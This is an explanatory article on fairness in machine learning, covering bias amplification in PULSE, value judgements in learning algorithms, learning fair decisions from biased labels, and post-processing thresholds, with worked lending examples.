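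Correcting the data would not have helped, because every name was already correct. Changing the rule from alphabetical to random order would have spread the delay across ethnic groups. Alphabetical order can be harmless in other settings, though. Stinson once supervised an exam in a hall where about 80 students had surnames beginning with Z, and all but one of them were Asian, but the sorting disadvantaged no one because the hall was as good as the others.

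The title of Stinson's paper comes from a chant by British students. When the UK cancelled its school-leaving exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, an algorithm adjusted the grades teachers had given. It tied each school's grades closely to its past results. If no student at a school had ever earned an A*, the top grade, the model could not predict one there, however good the student. Grades rose on average at private schools and fell at state schools in poor neighbourhoods.

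Stinson blames the requirement that individual grades follow the historical records so closely, not the records themselves, which were complete and reasonable to use. The records did already reflect unequal schools, as someone on LeCun's side could reply, but a looser model could have used them without ruling out an A*.

A rule can disadvantage a group even on invented data with no errors. Stinson cites work by Ghadiri and colleagues on k-means, a standard method that divides data into k clusters by placing k centres so that the total squared distance from each point to its nearest centre is as small as possible. Suppose a planner uses k-means to place two clinics along a road where 500 people live at kilometre 0, 500 at kilometre 10 and 10 at kilometre 30.

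| Clinic locations | Total squared distance | Journey for the 10 people at kilometre 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Kilometres 0 and 10.4 | about 3,900 | 19.6 km |
| Kilometres 5 and 30 | 25,000 | 0 km |

K-means produces the layout in the top row. A planner who instead minimised the average squared distance for whichever group was worse off, the ten remote residents or the other thousand, would choose the layout in the bottom row. The planner's objective, not the map, determines which layout is better. K-means counts every person equally, which is a value judgement that many people would defend.

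### When the output is more lopsided than the data

People wrote the rules for the clinics and the school classes, but PULSE is a harder case because its behaviour depends on a trained model. Its makers thought the bias probably came from StyleGAN's training data, but they allowed for other causes. The artist Mario Klingemann soon found evidence of another cause. He started the search from different random points and got more varied faces, including more non-white ones, from the same blurred Obama picture and the same StyleGAN model. However, a handful of pictures cannot show how often this would happen.

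Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, tested both explanations on cats and dogs. They trained a newer version of StyleGAN on a set that was 80% dogs, blurred new pictures, also 80% dogs, and reconstructed them with PULSE and with posterior sampling. Posterior sampling picks a possible original at random, with each one's chance of being picked equal to its probability given the blurred picture. The team then repeated the test with 80% cats. These are the results for pictures reduced to 8 × 8 pixels.

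| Training set and method | Cats turned into dogs | Dogs turned into cats | Rarer animal's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% dogs, PULSE | 101 of 125 (81%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 5% |
| 80% dogs, posterior sampling | 70 of 125 (56%) | 59 of 500 (12%) | 18% |
| 80% cats, PULSE | 1 of 500 (0.2%) | 123 of 125 (98%) | 0.5% |
| 80% cats, posterior sampling | 71 of 500 (14%) | 94 of 125 (75%) | 16% |

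Reversing the training mix reversed the errors, as LeCun's remark about Senegal would predict. But the method also mattered, because with the same trained generator and an input that was 20% cats, PULSE's output was 5% cats and posterior sampling's was 18%. Researchers use the term "bias amplification" for an increase in an existing imbalance.

A learning algorithm can add values that the data do not contain even when its arithmetic is correct. Suppose a cat would produce a particular blurred picture twice as often as a dog would, but dogs are four times as common. The odds are then 4 to 2 in favour of a dog, a probability of two thirds. A program that always returns the more probable animal will turn this picture, and every less catlike one, into a dog. If no picture is more catlike, cats disappear from the output. Posterior sampling, which chooses each animal in proportion to its probability,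 would return a cat for this picture one time in three. Taking a majority vote among raters has the same effect as always returning the more probable animal, because it removes the minority's answers from the labels.

The choice of loss function can matter as much as the search. During the Twitter dispute, the researcher El Mahdi El Mhamdi argued that training on the whole US population with squared error would make almost everyone look white, while absolute error might produce more Black faces. He was right that the choice matters, but in the simplest case absolute error favors the majority more than squared error does. If light skin is coded as 0 and dark skin as 1, and 80% of the faces matching a blurred picture have light skin, squared error is smallest at the average, 0.2. Absolute error is smallest at the median, 0, so it removes the minority completely.

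Classifiers were already known to amplify associations in their training data. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao and colleagues found that an image-labelling model associated cooking with women more strongly than its training pictures did. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall and colleagues, 2022) linked the strength of the effect to factors including the model's capacity, its overconfidence and the amount of training data. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (2023), Dooley and colleagues searched architectures and training settings for face recognition and found combinations that were both fairer and more accurate than the usual ones.

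Posterior sampling removes most of the amplification, but it makes roughly as many mistakes on cats as on dogs. Because there are fewer cats, each cat is much more likely to come out wrong. Jalal and colleagues prove that when one group is a majority and blurring can confuse it with others, no method can both keep each group's share of the output equal to its share of the input and get every group right at the same rate. The pictures do not determine which of these two goals matters more.

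The team also reconstructed Obama's face, and the result kept more of his features than PULSE's did. But the two methods used different generators for faces, so this comparison is much weaker evidence about the method than the animal comparison.

### Why rare examples lose out

Hooker (2021) argues in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* that design choices contribute to harm, so a model does not merely reflect its dataset. She adds that recognising this is useful because changing a design can be easier than collecting comprehensive data. Stinson quotes her point that choices of architecture, loss and training settings "express a preference for final model behavior".

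Three of these choices, the length of training, compression and privacy protection, look like routine engineering but can do the most harm to a model's performance on rare examples. To see why, suppose a lender has files on 1,000 borrowers, of whom 990 have ordinary jobs and 10 do seasonal work. All of them repaid, and every label is correct. The model has one weight for ordinary jobs and another for seasonal work, both starting at zero, so everyone begins with a score of 0.5. Each training step averages the changes over all 1,000 files, with a step size of 1.

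At first the weight for ordinary jobs rises 99 times as fast, because 99 times as many files raise it. After 100 steps, borrowers with ordinary jobs score about 0.99 and seasonal workers about 0.61. Seasonal workers need roughly 9,900 steps to reach 0.99. By step 100 the average loss is already low, and a developer might reasonably stop there to save money. With a threshold of 0.7, the lender would then reject every seasonal worker.

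Compression reduces the computing resources a trained model needs to run. A common method, pruning, sets the smallest weights to zero. After 100 steps, the weight for seasonal work is about 0.4 and the other weight is about 4.6, so pruning removes the first. The ten seasonal workers' scores return to 0.5, and nobody else's score changes. A developer who checks only the average loss would barely notice the change.

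Privacy protection can have a similar effect. Differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about any one person by capping each file's influence on training and adding random noise. Before averaging, the 990 ordinary files raise their weight by a total of 495 in the first step, while the ten seasonal files raise theirs by 5. Random noise of about 5 hardly affects the larger total but can cancel the smaller one. Stinson makes the related point that anonymised data may either leave people with disabilities easy to re-identify or blur their records so much that the data no longer represent them.

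In a real network, common and rare cases share many weights, so the effects are less simple than this. Sharing can improve the network's performance on rare cases that resemble common ones and worsen it on those that don't.

### Why the data cannot choose the rule

A careful engineer might avoid the worst of these design choices. But Gabbrielle Johnson (2024) argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that even an ideal engineer, free of prejudice and commercial pressure, could not build a learning algorithm for real decisions without relying on values.

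Her argument starts from the fact that learning goes beyond the evidence. Suppose every past borrower who repaid had both a high income and a long-held job, and every defaulter had neither. "Approve people with high incomes" and "approve people with long-held jobs" both fit every file. The two rules give different results for an applicant with a high income and a new job, and the files don't settle which is right. More files might eliminate one of these rules, but countless others would still fit, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

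A learning algorithm therefore needs some further basis for choosing between rules, such as a preference for simple ones. Defenders of value-free science accept that scientists need such assumptions too, but want to limit them to epistemic values, which concern only truth. The usual list, from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, is accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

Johnson argues, following the philosopher Helen Longino, that no one can separate epistemic values from social ones. One reason is that the use of Kuhn's list needs justification. His list favours theories that agree with accepted ones, while Longino's alternative list favours novelty because accepted theories have often helped to hide women's oppression. Choosing between the lists depends partly on whether one wants to preserve the status quo.

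Johnson also thinks that a seemingly neutral standard can take on the values of its surroundings. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which US regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. A single dose was simple, but it treated men's metabolism as the norm. Two decades later, research found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose.

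The Ambien case shows that simplicity can conceal a social assumption. It less clearly shows that epistemic and social values are inseparable, because the shared dose was wrong for women, so someone who cared only about accuracy also had a good reason to reject it.

Johnson's other main argument builds on a point the philosopher Richard Rudner made in 1953, that how sure we should be before accepting a claim depends on how serious it would be to get it wrong. She applies this to a program that detects people in images. An accuracy of 75% would be tolerable for switching on office lights, but not for stopping a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. The lender's threshold raised the same issue.

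One reply is that an algorithm can report a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Rudner anticipated this, arguing that reporting a probability means accepting that it is right, which can also be a harmful mistake. Critics answer that reporting a probability only expresses a degree of confidence and doesn't involve accepting anything. Johnson leaves open whether a sufficiently idealised algorithm could escape Rudner's argument on those grounds, but notes that this would be of limited use because most real systems go on to classify people.

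### Which choices involve more than truth?

In *Values in Machine Learning*, a December 2025 reply, Sterkenburg agrees that value judgements are unavoidable in practice but thinks parts of Johnson's argument reach their conclusions too quickly. He looks only at the learning algorithm, leaving aside the choice of data and the use of the finished model. He divides the algorithm into a general learning rule and a set of assumptions about the subject at hand.

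For classification, the basic learning rule is empirical risk minimisation. The developer fixes a set H of candidate rules, and the algorithm picks the rule h in H that makes the fewest mistakes on n training examples:

choose h in H to minimise (1/n) × (number of examples where h(x) ≠ y)

Developers have a mathematical reason to keep H small. If the examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, a standard result limits how far the chosen rule can fall short of the best candidate in H. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 candidates, the gap in error rates is at most 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. With 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, the guarantee weakens to about 22 points. A developer can therefore prefer simplicity for its stronger guarantee of accuracy, without any political or aesthetic motive. Large neural networks often do much better than this kind of theory predicts, for reasons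 researchers do not fully understand, so such theory cannot justify every modern design.

No single H works for every problem, so the developer has to make assumptions about the subject. Sterkenburg's example is a network for reading handwritten digits that LeCun and colleagues worked on in 1989. They designed it to look for the same local features in every part of an image. This excluded many rules that would have fitted the training examples, but they based the design on the factual assumption that a feature that helps to identify a shape in one corner is likely to help in another.

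So the data may leave a gap that other beliefs about the world can fill, which is why Sterkenburg rejects the inference that moral or political values must settle what the evidence does not. A sceptic could ask what justifies those beliefs. As David Hume argued in the eighteenth century, there may be no ultimate justification for expecting the future to resemble the past, but moral and political values would not provide one either.

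Sterkenburg thinks other considerations become unavoidable when researchers turn these principles into a working program. Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of mistakes directly, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves that number the same, so LeCun's team minimised squared error instead. They also had to choose the starting weights and keep the computation manageable. The evidence did not determine any of these choices, and other options would have been just as defensible.

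Sterkenburg leaves open whether computational convenience counts as a value. Saving computing time is not in itself a preference for some people over others, but it can have that effect, as it does when the lender stops training at step 100. He also doubts that anyone can neatly separate the learning algorithm from the rest of a project. The choice of loss, for example, is partly a decision about what problem to solve.

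Sterkenburg does not assess Rudner's argument about mistakes, though he says philosophers generally consider it the strongest. It is also the most relevant here, because a developer who chooses a loss function has to decide how heavily to penalise each kind of mistake, and treating all mistakes as equally bad is still a choice. But a choice that involves values need not produce a tendency to favour any particular group. Experiments like the one with cats and dogs can test whether it does.

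Published papers offer some evidence of what researchers aim for when they make these choices. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and recorded the qualities each presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned justice or autonomy, and 98% mentioned no possible negative effects. The sample is now old, and a paper's stated aims are only indirect evidence of how a model behaves. Still, developers have little reason to check what happened to the ten seasonal workers when their field rewards average performance and efficiency.

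### What LeCun's claim gets right

An algorithm can amplify an imbalance only if the data contain one. In the animal experiment, PULSE had no built-in bias towards dogs and favoured whichever animal was more common. If the lender had 500 files of each type, both weights would rise at the same rate. Even the Toronto delay depended on a real difference in surnames. In all these cases the algorithm turned a difference in the data into a disadvantage, and the data determined who was disadvantaged. LeCun was right that a standard network has no inherent bias towards white faces.

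The algorithm contributes a standard for whose errors matter, usually one that favours the common case over the rare one. The people who choose the objective and the method set that standard, and they could choose differently with the same data. The algorithm can therefore add a value in this general sense, but it does not create a preference for a particular group out of nothing.

As a remedy, LeCun proposed equalising how often each category of example appears during training. One researcher replied that this is an algorithmic choice. Equalising the categories also requires someone to know what they are. *Bias in the Machine?*, an article on AI ethics, reports Hooker's view that data fixes require developers to know in advance which attributes lead to harm and to have complete, reliable labels for them, which is rarely the case.

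The choice of categories can make equal treatment impossible. Suppose a program reconstructs blurred faces of white, South Asian and East Asian people, and sometimes turns a South Asian face into an East Asian one. That is an error if the two groups are counted separately, but not if they are counted together as Asian. The success rate for Asian people as a whole is therefore higher than the average for the two groups, so if all three groups have the same success rate, Asian people as a whole will have a higher rate than white people. Jalal and colleagues prove that no method can equalise the rates under both groupings unless it can always tell South Asian and East Asian faces apart.

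"Unbiased data" is ambiguous. As The Verge points out, a set of faces that accurately represented the UK population would be mostly white, and a model trained on it would probably work better on white faces. A set with equal numbers from each ethnic group would misrepresent the population but might well produce a fairer tool.

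## Can a model trained on biased labels still learn the right decisions?

Suppose the lender cannot correct the old files in which its loan officers marked down sound applicants from group B. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that in some circumstances the lender can still learn the right decisions from those files, just by requiring the model to satisfy equal opportunity.

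When the labels are wrong, a model that fits them better can make worse decisions. People usually expect a fairness requirement to reduce accuracy because it rules out some models that fit the labels better, but that reasoning depends on the labels being correct.

### A model of a biased labeller

Blum and Stangl imagine two groups, A and B, with B making up a share r of the population. Each group has a best rule, the one that makes the fewest mistakes with the available features. The two rules approve the same share p of their groups and have the same natural error rate η, so each decision is wrong with probability η. Equal shares of the two groups are therefore truly qualified.

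Group A's data are accurate, but group B's may have two kinds of error. Some members may be missing, because each qualified member stays in the data with probability β₊ and each unqualified member with probability β₋. The labeller then changes each remaining qualified member's label from positive to negative with probability ν.

For example, suppose each group has 1,000 applicants and nobody is missing, with p = 0.5, η = 0.2 and ν = 0.4. Half of each group is truly qualified. The table shows the results for group B.

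| Group B applicants | Truly qualified | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 whom the best rule approves | 400 | 240 | 260 |
| 500 whom the best rule rejects | 100 | 60 | 440 |

Only 48% of the 500 people the lender should approve now have a positive label. Approving them all would contradict 260 labels, while rejecting them all would contradict 240, so a model trained only to fit the labels rejects everyone in group B.

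### Why equal opportunity helps

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among people with positive labels. The best rule approves 400 of the 500 people labelled positive in group A and 240 of the 300 in group B, which is 80% in each group. The labeller removed the same fraction of positive labels from both rows of the table, so the rate did not change. The best rule therefore satisfies equal opportunity even on the biased labels.

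Rejecting all of group B does not satisfy it, unless the lender rejects all of group A as well.

| Rule | Apparent mistakes, group A | Apparent mistakes, group B | Total | Equal opportunity on the recorded labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule for each group | 200 | 320 | 520 | Yes |
| Best rule for A, reject all of B | 200 | 300 | 500 | No |
| Reject everyone | 500 | 300 | 800 | Yes |
| Approve everyone | 500 | 700 | 1,200 | Yes |

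The requirement changes the result of training from the second row to the first, because rejecting group B would then mean rejecting group A too, and group A's labels are accurate.

Blum and Stangl's theorem says that the best rule has the fewest apparent mistakes of any rule satisfying equal opportunity if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

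The first condition means that the best rule makes fewer apparent mistakes than rejecting everyone, and the second that it makes fewer than approving everyone. These two comparisons are enough because Blum and Stangl show that any other rule satisfying equal opportunity makes at least as many apparent mistakes as some mixture of the best rule and one of these two extremes.

In the example, the second condition always holds and the first reduces to 0.6 − 0.64r > 0, so the method works as long as group B makes up less than about 94% of applicants. With groups of equal size, it would work even if the labeller hid almost 75% of group B's positive labels. If group B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, both conditions hold for any amount of bias that doesn't eliminate a category entirely.

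Equalised odds, the stricter criterion, excludes the best rule here because it also requires equal approval rates among people labelled negative. Under the best rule, those rates are 0.20 in group A (100 of 500) and 0.37 in group B (260 of 700). Group B's rate is higher because the 260 include 160 qualified people whom the labeller marked down, and approving them counts as a mistake on the recorded labels.

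### How much depends on the assumptions

The labeller in this model ignores how strong an application is when deciding whose label to change. Suppose instead that the officers hid the same number of positive labels, 200, but only among people the best rule approves. The rule would then approve 200 of the 300 people in group B who still have positive labels, or 67%, compared with 80% in group A, so it would no longer satisfy equal opportunity.

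The groups also have to be equally qualified. Suppose the best rule approved only 30% of group B, with the same natural error rate and unbiased labels. It would then approve 63% of group B's qualified members and 80% of group A's, so equal opportunity would again exclude the most accurate decisions. Blum and Stangl acknowledge that their model is stylised, and they assume unlimited training data.

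*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) relaxes some of these assumptions. It starts from the fact that random flips lower every group B member's chance of a positive label without changing how the members rank against each other. In the example, chances of 80% and 20% become 48% and 12%. A model that learns from the biased labels can still rank group B's applicants correctly, so it only needs a different cut-off for that group.

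Using this approach, they prove that Blum and Stangl's two conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also let the natural error rate vary from person to person, provided it stays below a fixed limit of less than one half. They get a similar result for any population distribution when the model may refer unclear cases to a human. On the cases it doesn't refer, the fair model trained on biased data makes the right decisions, as long as the right decisions themselves satisfy equal opportunity. This last condition is strong, and it appears in different forms throughout their results.

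Sharma and Deshpande also revise Blum and Stangl's view that demographic parity is inadequate. In Blum and Stangl's counterexample, half of group B's qualified members are missing from the data, so a perfect rule that approves half of group A approves only a third of the remaining members of group B. Sharma and Deshpande work out exactly when demographic parity succeeds. It succeeds in the example above because nobody is missing and the best rule therefore approves half of each group.

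Bias can also compound. Suppose the groups are the same size and the same labeller processes the records several times, removing 40% of group B's remaining positive labels each time. After two rounds, 36% of those labels remain, which is enough to recover the best rule. After three rounds, only 22% remain, which is below the required 25%, so the lender rejects everyone.

### Giving some examples more weight

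The lender could make group B's positive labels count for more in training instead of restricting the model. Blum and Stangl suggest choosing a weight that gives group B the same balance of positive and negative labels as group A. Group A has 500 of each, while group B has 300 positive and 700 negative, so each positive label in group B gets a weight of 700/300, or about 2.33. Among the 500 people in group B whom the best rule approves, the 240 positive labels now count as 560, against 260 negative ones. Among the other 500, the 60 positive labels count as 140, against 440 negative ones. A model trained in the ordinary way on these weighted labels then approves the first 500 people and rejects the rest.

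This reweighting fails when two kinds of bias cancel out in a group's share of positive labels. Suppose 200 of group B's 800 members are qualified and the best rule identifies them perfectly. Two thirds of the unqualified members are missing from the data, and the labeller wrongly gives half of the qualified members negative labels. That leaves 400 people, 100 of whom have positive labels. The share is still a quarter, as in group A, so the weight is 1 and nothing changes. Because half of the qualified people have negative labels, approving them all produces as many training errors as rejecting them all. Training with an equal opportunity constraint can still recover the best rule in such cases.

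*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) develops a more general form of reweighting. It assumes that a true label function, which gives the probability that a person with certain features deserves a positive label, satisfies the chosen fairness criterion. It also assumes that the labeller means to be accurate but is biased, and so uses the label function closest to the true one among those with the same amount of bias. The paper measures closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

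In the simplest version, the recorded odds of a positive label are too low by the same factor for everyone in the group:

true odds = w × recorded odds

The lender can undo this by weighting each positive example from the group by w/(1 + w) and each negative one by 1/(1 + w). The lender doesn't know w, so the algorithm searches for it. The algorithm starts with equal weights, trains a model and compares the group's approval rate with the overall rate. If the group's rate is too low, the algorithm raises w and trains again, repeating the cycle a set number of times. The method leaves the labels unchanged, which Jiang and Nachum consider an advantage because a court might regard altered labels as falsified data.

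They prove that training on the biased labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of applicant count for more than before. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible model approaches the true label function, but the amount needed can be very large. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(4+2D)), where n is the number of examples and D is the number of features. With ten features, halving this error takes about 17 million times as many examples, although the guarantee improves if the features mostly vary together.

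The labeller here also differs slightly from Blum and Stangl's, who reduces probabilities rather than odds by a fixed factor. If the lender applied w = 2.33 to the earlier example, the recorded 48% and 12% would become 68% and 24%, when the true figures are 80% and 20%. The lender would still make the right decisions, but the inaccurate scores would matter if it used them to set interest rates.

Jiang and Nachum compared their method with unconstrained training and two other fairness methods on five standard datasets. Their method had the smallest fairness violation in 15 of 20 comparisons. But they measured accuracy against the recorded labels, so these tests can't show whether the method recovered the true ones. On data about crime in American communities, enforcing demographic parity raised the error rate from 12% to 30%, but some of the added errors may be cases where the model was right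 and the recorded label was wrong.

In one experiment, researchers changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images in a set of handwritten digits to "2". Measured against correct labels, a model trained normally on the altered data was 88.2% accurate, one trained with the researchers' method for learning from biased labels was 96.2% accurate, and one trained on correct labels was 97.9% accurate. To get the 96.2% result, the researchers had to specify that 2s should make up 10% of the model's predictions.

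### One set of labels, two explanations

The lender has no such figure for group B. It sees only that 50% of group A and 30% of group B have positive labels. One explanation is that the groups are equally qualified and the labeller hid 40% of group B's positive labels. Another is that the labeller was honest and fewer members of group B are qualified.

| | Equal groups, biased labeller | Unequal groups, honest labeller |
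|---|---|---|
| Group B members labelled positive | 300 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Group B members truly qualified | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Qualified people among the 500 strongest applicants | 400 | 240 |
| Most accurate decision on those 500 | Approve | Reject |

Both explanations predict the same files, down to the proportion of positive labels at each level of income or debt, so collecting a million more files from the same officers would not show which one is true. If the lender wrongly assumes the first explanation, it lends to 260 people who cannot repay, and if it wrongly assumes the second, it turns away 400 people who would have repaid.

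*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces much of the disagreement about fair algorithms to the gap between the qualities a decision-maker cares about, called the construct space, and the measurements available, called the observed space. For example, a college might care about an applicant's determination but have only a survey score. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so people have to make assumptions about it.

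Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions. "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements accurately reflect the real qualities. Someone who believes this should treat people with similar records similarly. "We're all equal" means that the groups have essentially the same distribution of qualities, so any large difference in the records comes from how people produced them. That belief is a good reason to equalise results between groups. Both assumptions can be wrong, because the groups can really differ while the measurements are also biased. In that case, equalising results can work against the better-qualified group.

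The second assumption also has a moral version. A college may accept that groups of applicants differ in attainment but decide to treat them as equal, because the difference comes from schools and neighbourhoods the applicants did not choose. The mathematics is the same, but no evidence about attainment could prove this version wrong. The result of Blum and Stangl's theorem counts as more accurate only if the factual version is true.

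Sometimes outside evidence favours one assumption. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) gives the example of a group whose members are more likely to be arrested for the same crime. Re-arrest records then overstate that group's re-offending, but the true rate is usually impossible to measure. Blum and Stangl point out that, for some crimes, other research suggests groups offend at similar rates despite very different arrest rates. In the hospital study, the researchers could tell that cost was a biased label because they also had medical records.

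*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect label bias without outside information. The method checks whether a model separates positive from negative examples less accurately in one group than in the other, since false labels blur the distinction. In the lender's files, the model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one 80% of the time in group A and 71% in group B, counting ties as half. This gap is a useful warning sign, but the figures would be the same if the labeller were honest, so the check cannot establish whether the labels are biased.

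### Tests against correct labels

To test whether any of this works in practice, researchers need data with both biased and correct labels, which they can get by adding bias deliberately. Ceccon and colleagues took seven datasets, changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, and tested ordinary models on unchanged labels. The table shows how far the models departed from equal opportunity, with zero meaning no gap between the groups.

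| Dataset and groups | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Employment, white people and others | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The damage was much smaller in the employment data, where a person's ethnicity is hard to predict from the other features. A model can apply a labeller's prejudice to a group only if its inputs indicate, at least roughly, who belongs to that group.

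Changing a fifth of the labels often did more harm than leaving the group out of the training data. Omitting the group gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons, though several of the differences were tiny. This fits Blum and Stangl's remark that the lender can learn the rule from group A alone if the same rule suits both groups. The result is also a reason to be cautious about adding more examples from a neglected group before checking their labels.

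These experiments measure the harm from biased labels, not how well remedies work. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) reports an early test of remedies, with discouraging results. Two fairness methods trained on deliberately biased labels produced smaller gaps between groups than two methods designed for mislabelled data in general, but their predictions were less accurate. The fairness methods apparently narrowed the gaps partly by changing decisions for the wrong people, and they did worse as the labels became more biased.

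Real prejudice may not resemble randomly flipped labels, so a dataset of 856 school students that includes biased human guesses is especially valuable. Its creators, Lenders and Calders, primed people to be biased against boys, then asked them to guess from each student's details whether the student had passed. Because the actual results were already known, developers can train a model on the biased guesses and score it against those results.

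Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, scored a range of fairness methods against both biased labels, which were guesses, and the actual results. The fairer models were less accurate when scored on the biased labels, as most earlier benchmarks had found, but more accurate when scored on the actual results. The methods that offered the best compromise between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the actual results, so a developer who had only the biased labels would have chosen the wrong method.

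This supports Blum and Stangl's central claim that a fairness requirement can improve accuracy when the labels are biased. However, it doesn't test their exact conditions, and one small dataset is weak evidence. The exam results may also be somewhat biased.

*ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet et al., 2025) describes the labeller's bias instead of imposing a fairness criterion. A neural network estimates the true probability of a positive label, and a short program converts that estimate into a probability for the recorded label. For the lender's group B, the program would multiply by 0.6, because 60% of true positives are recorded as positive. Training compares the converted probability with the recorded labels, so the network has to estimate 80% and 20% to match the recorded rates of 48% and 12%. Unlike the single weight, this recovers the scores as well as the decisions.

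On artificial data, Adriaensen and colleagues' method came close to a model trained on correct labels when it was given the true rate of bias, and small errors in that rate did little harm. Its advantage over methods that equalise approval rates was clearest when the groups really differed. It removed only the part of the difference that came from the labeller, whereas those methods removed all of it.

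Results on the school data were more mixed. The method predicted the students' actual results better than the rival methods and came closer to the real difference between boys and girls, but it did worse than a model trained on the actual results. The guessers probably had other biases that the program didn't describe. As in Defrance and colleagues' test, scoring the methods against the biased guesses would have made the rival methods look better. A simpler program, which assumed that nobody had guessed a pass for a student who failed, did better than the full one. The data include only 67 girls and 82 boys who failed, too few to estimate well how often guessers made that mistake.

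The team also used photographs of celebrities, with original and corrected labels for whether the person's mouth was slightly open. Mislabelling was related to whether the person was smiling or had high cheekbones and whether the picture was blurry. Allowing for all three worked much better than allowing for any one alone, but it recovered only part of the accuracy gained by training on the corrected labels.

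Adriaensen and colleagues did not let the system learn the rate of bias from the biased labels, because many combinations of rate and model would fit those labels equally well. Someone has to supply the rate from background knowledge or estimate it from a subset with correct labels. That subset can be fairly small. To measure a 40% flip rate to within 5 percentage points, the lender would need to find about 370 people in group B who repay and check how the officers labeled them. If half of group B is qualified, that means lending to about 740 of its applicants chosen at random, including many whom the officers would have refused.

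## What do fairness corrections applied after training change?

An organisation that buys a scoring model and cannot retrain it can still correct its decisions by post-processing.

The term "post-processing" comes from a common way of sorting fairness corrections by when developers make them. Pre-processing changes the training data, as Chen and Joo did when they relabelled faces. In-processing changes the goal of training, for example by penalising gaps between groups, or by requiring equal opportunity as Blum and Stangl proposed. Post-processing starts from a finished model's outputs. Some papers use the term more loosely, such as *SWiFT* (2025), a paper on medical images that counts adjustments to a trained model's parameters as post-processing. In the narrower sense, post-processing leaves the parameters unchanged.

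### A threshold for each group

The best-known method comes from the paper that introduced equal opportunity and equalised odds. Suppose a lender's model sorts applicants into three bands, and an applicant's chance of repaying depends only on their band. Each group has 100 applicants, but group A has more in the high band.

| Score band | Would repay | Group A: applicants (repayers) | Group B: applicants (repayers) |
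|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 40 (36) | 20 (18) |
| Middle | 60% | 30 (18) | 40 (24) |
| Low | 20% | 30 (6) | 40 (8) |
| Total | | 100 (60) | 100 (50) |

If the lender approves only the high band, it reaches 36 of group A's 60 repayers (60%) and 18 of group B's 50 (36%). Lowering group B's threshold to include the middle band would overshoot, reaching 84% of its repayers. Hardt and colleagues handle such cases by randomising between two thresholds. The lender approves everyone in group B's high band and tosses a coin for each person in its middle band. On average, that adds 20 people, 12 of whom repay, so the lender reaches 30 of group B's 50 repayers, or 60%.

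The model's parameters and everyone's scores are the same as before, but the mistakes now affect different people. The lender refuses 20 of group B's repayers instead of 32. It also lends to 10 of group B's 50 defaulters instead of 2, which raises the group's false positive rate (the share of defaulters who get loans) to 20%, compared with 10% in group A. People in the middle band are equally likely to repay in both groups, but half of those in group B get loans and none of those in group A do. With a more finely graded score, the lender could usually reach exactly 60% with a single threshold and avoid the lottery.

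The lender could also satisfy equal opportunity by treating group A worse. If it approved a random 24 of the 40 people in group A's high band, it would approve 36% of repayers in both groups. Hardt and colleagues' method minimises the total cost of mistakes, so the result depends on how much the lender thinks a default costs. If a default loses twice what a repaid loan earns, approving the 20 extra people in group B costs as much as 4 repaid loans earn, while refusing 16 people in group A costs as much as 11.2 earn. If a default loses four times what a repaid loan earns, those costs become 20 and 8, and the method turns away good customers from group A.

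### Equalising both kinds of mistake

Equalised odds is harder to achieve because moving a threshold changes two rates at once. Let T be the share of repayers who get loans and F the share of defaulters who do. Each threshold gives a group one pair (F, T), and randomising between two thresholds gives any pair on the straight line between theirs. The lender needs a pair that every group can reach. Among those pairs, it chooses the one that minimises

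(cost of a bad loan) × (share of defaulters) × F + (cost of a wrong refusal) × (share of repayers) × (1 − T)

With only two rates to choose, a computer can solve this quickly. The table compares the possible rules for the lender.

| Rule | Repayers approved, A and B | Defaulters approved, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| High band only | 60% and 36% | 10% and 4% |
| Also half of B's middle band | 60% and 60% | 10% and 20% |
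| 60% of A's high band, all of B's | 36% and 36% | 6% and 4% |
| 80% of A's high band and 40% of its middle band; all of B's high band and half of its middle band | 60% and 60% | 20% and 20% |

The last rule satisfies equalised odds only by making worse decisions about group A than the lender could have made. It approves as many of group A's repayers as before and twice as many of the group's defaulters, and nobody in group B gains. In general, under equalised odds, no group can get more accurate decisions than the score allows for the group it predicts worst.

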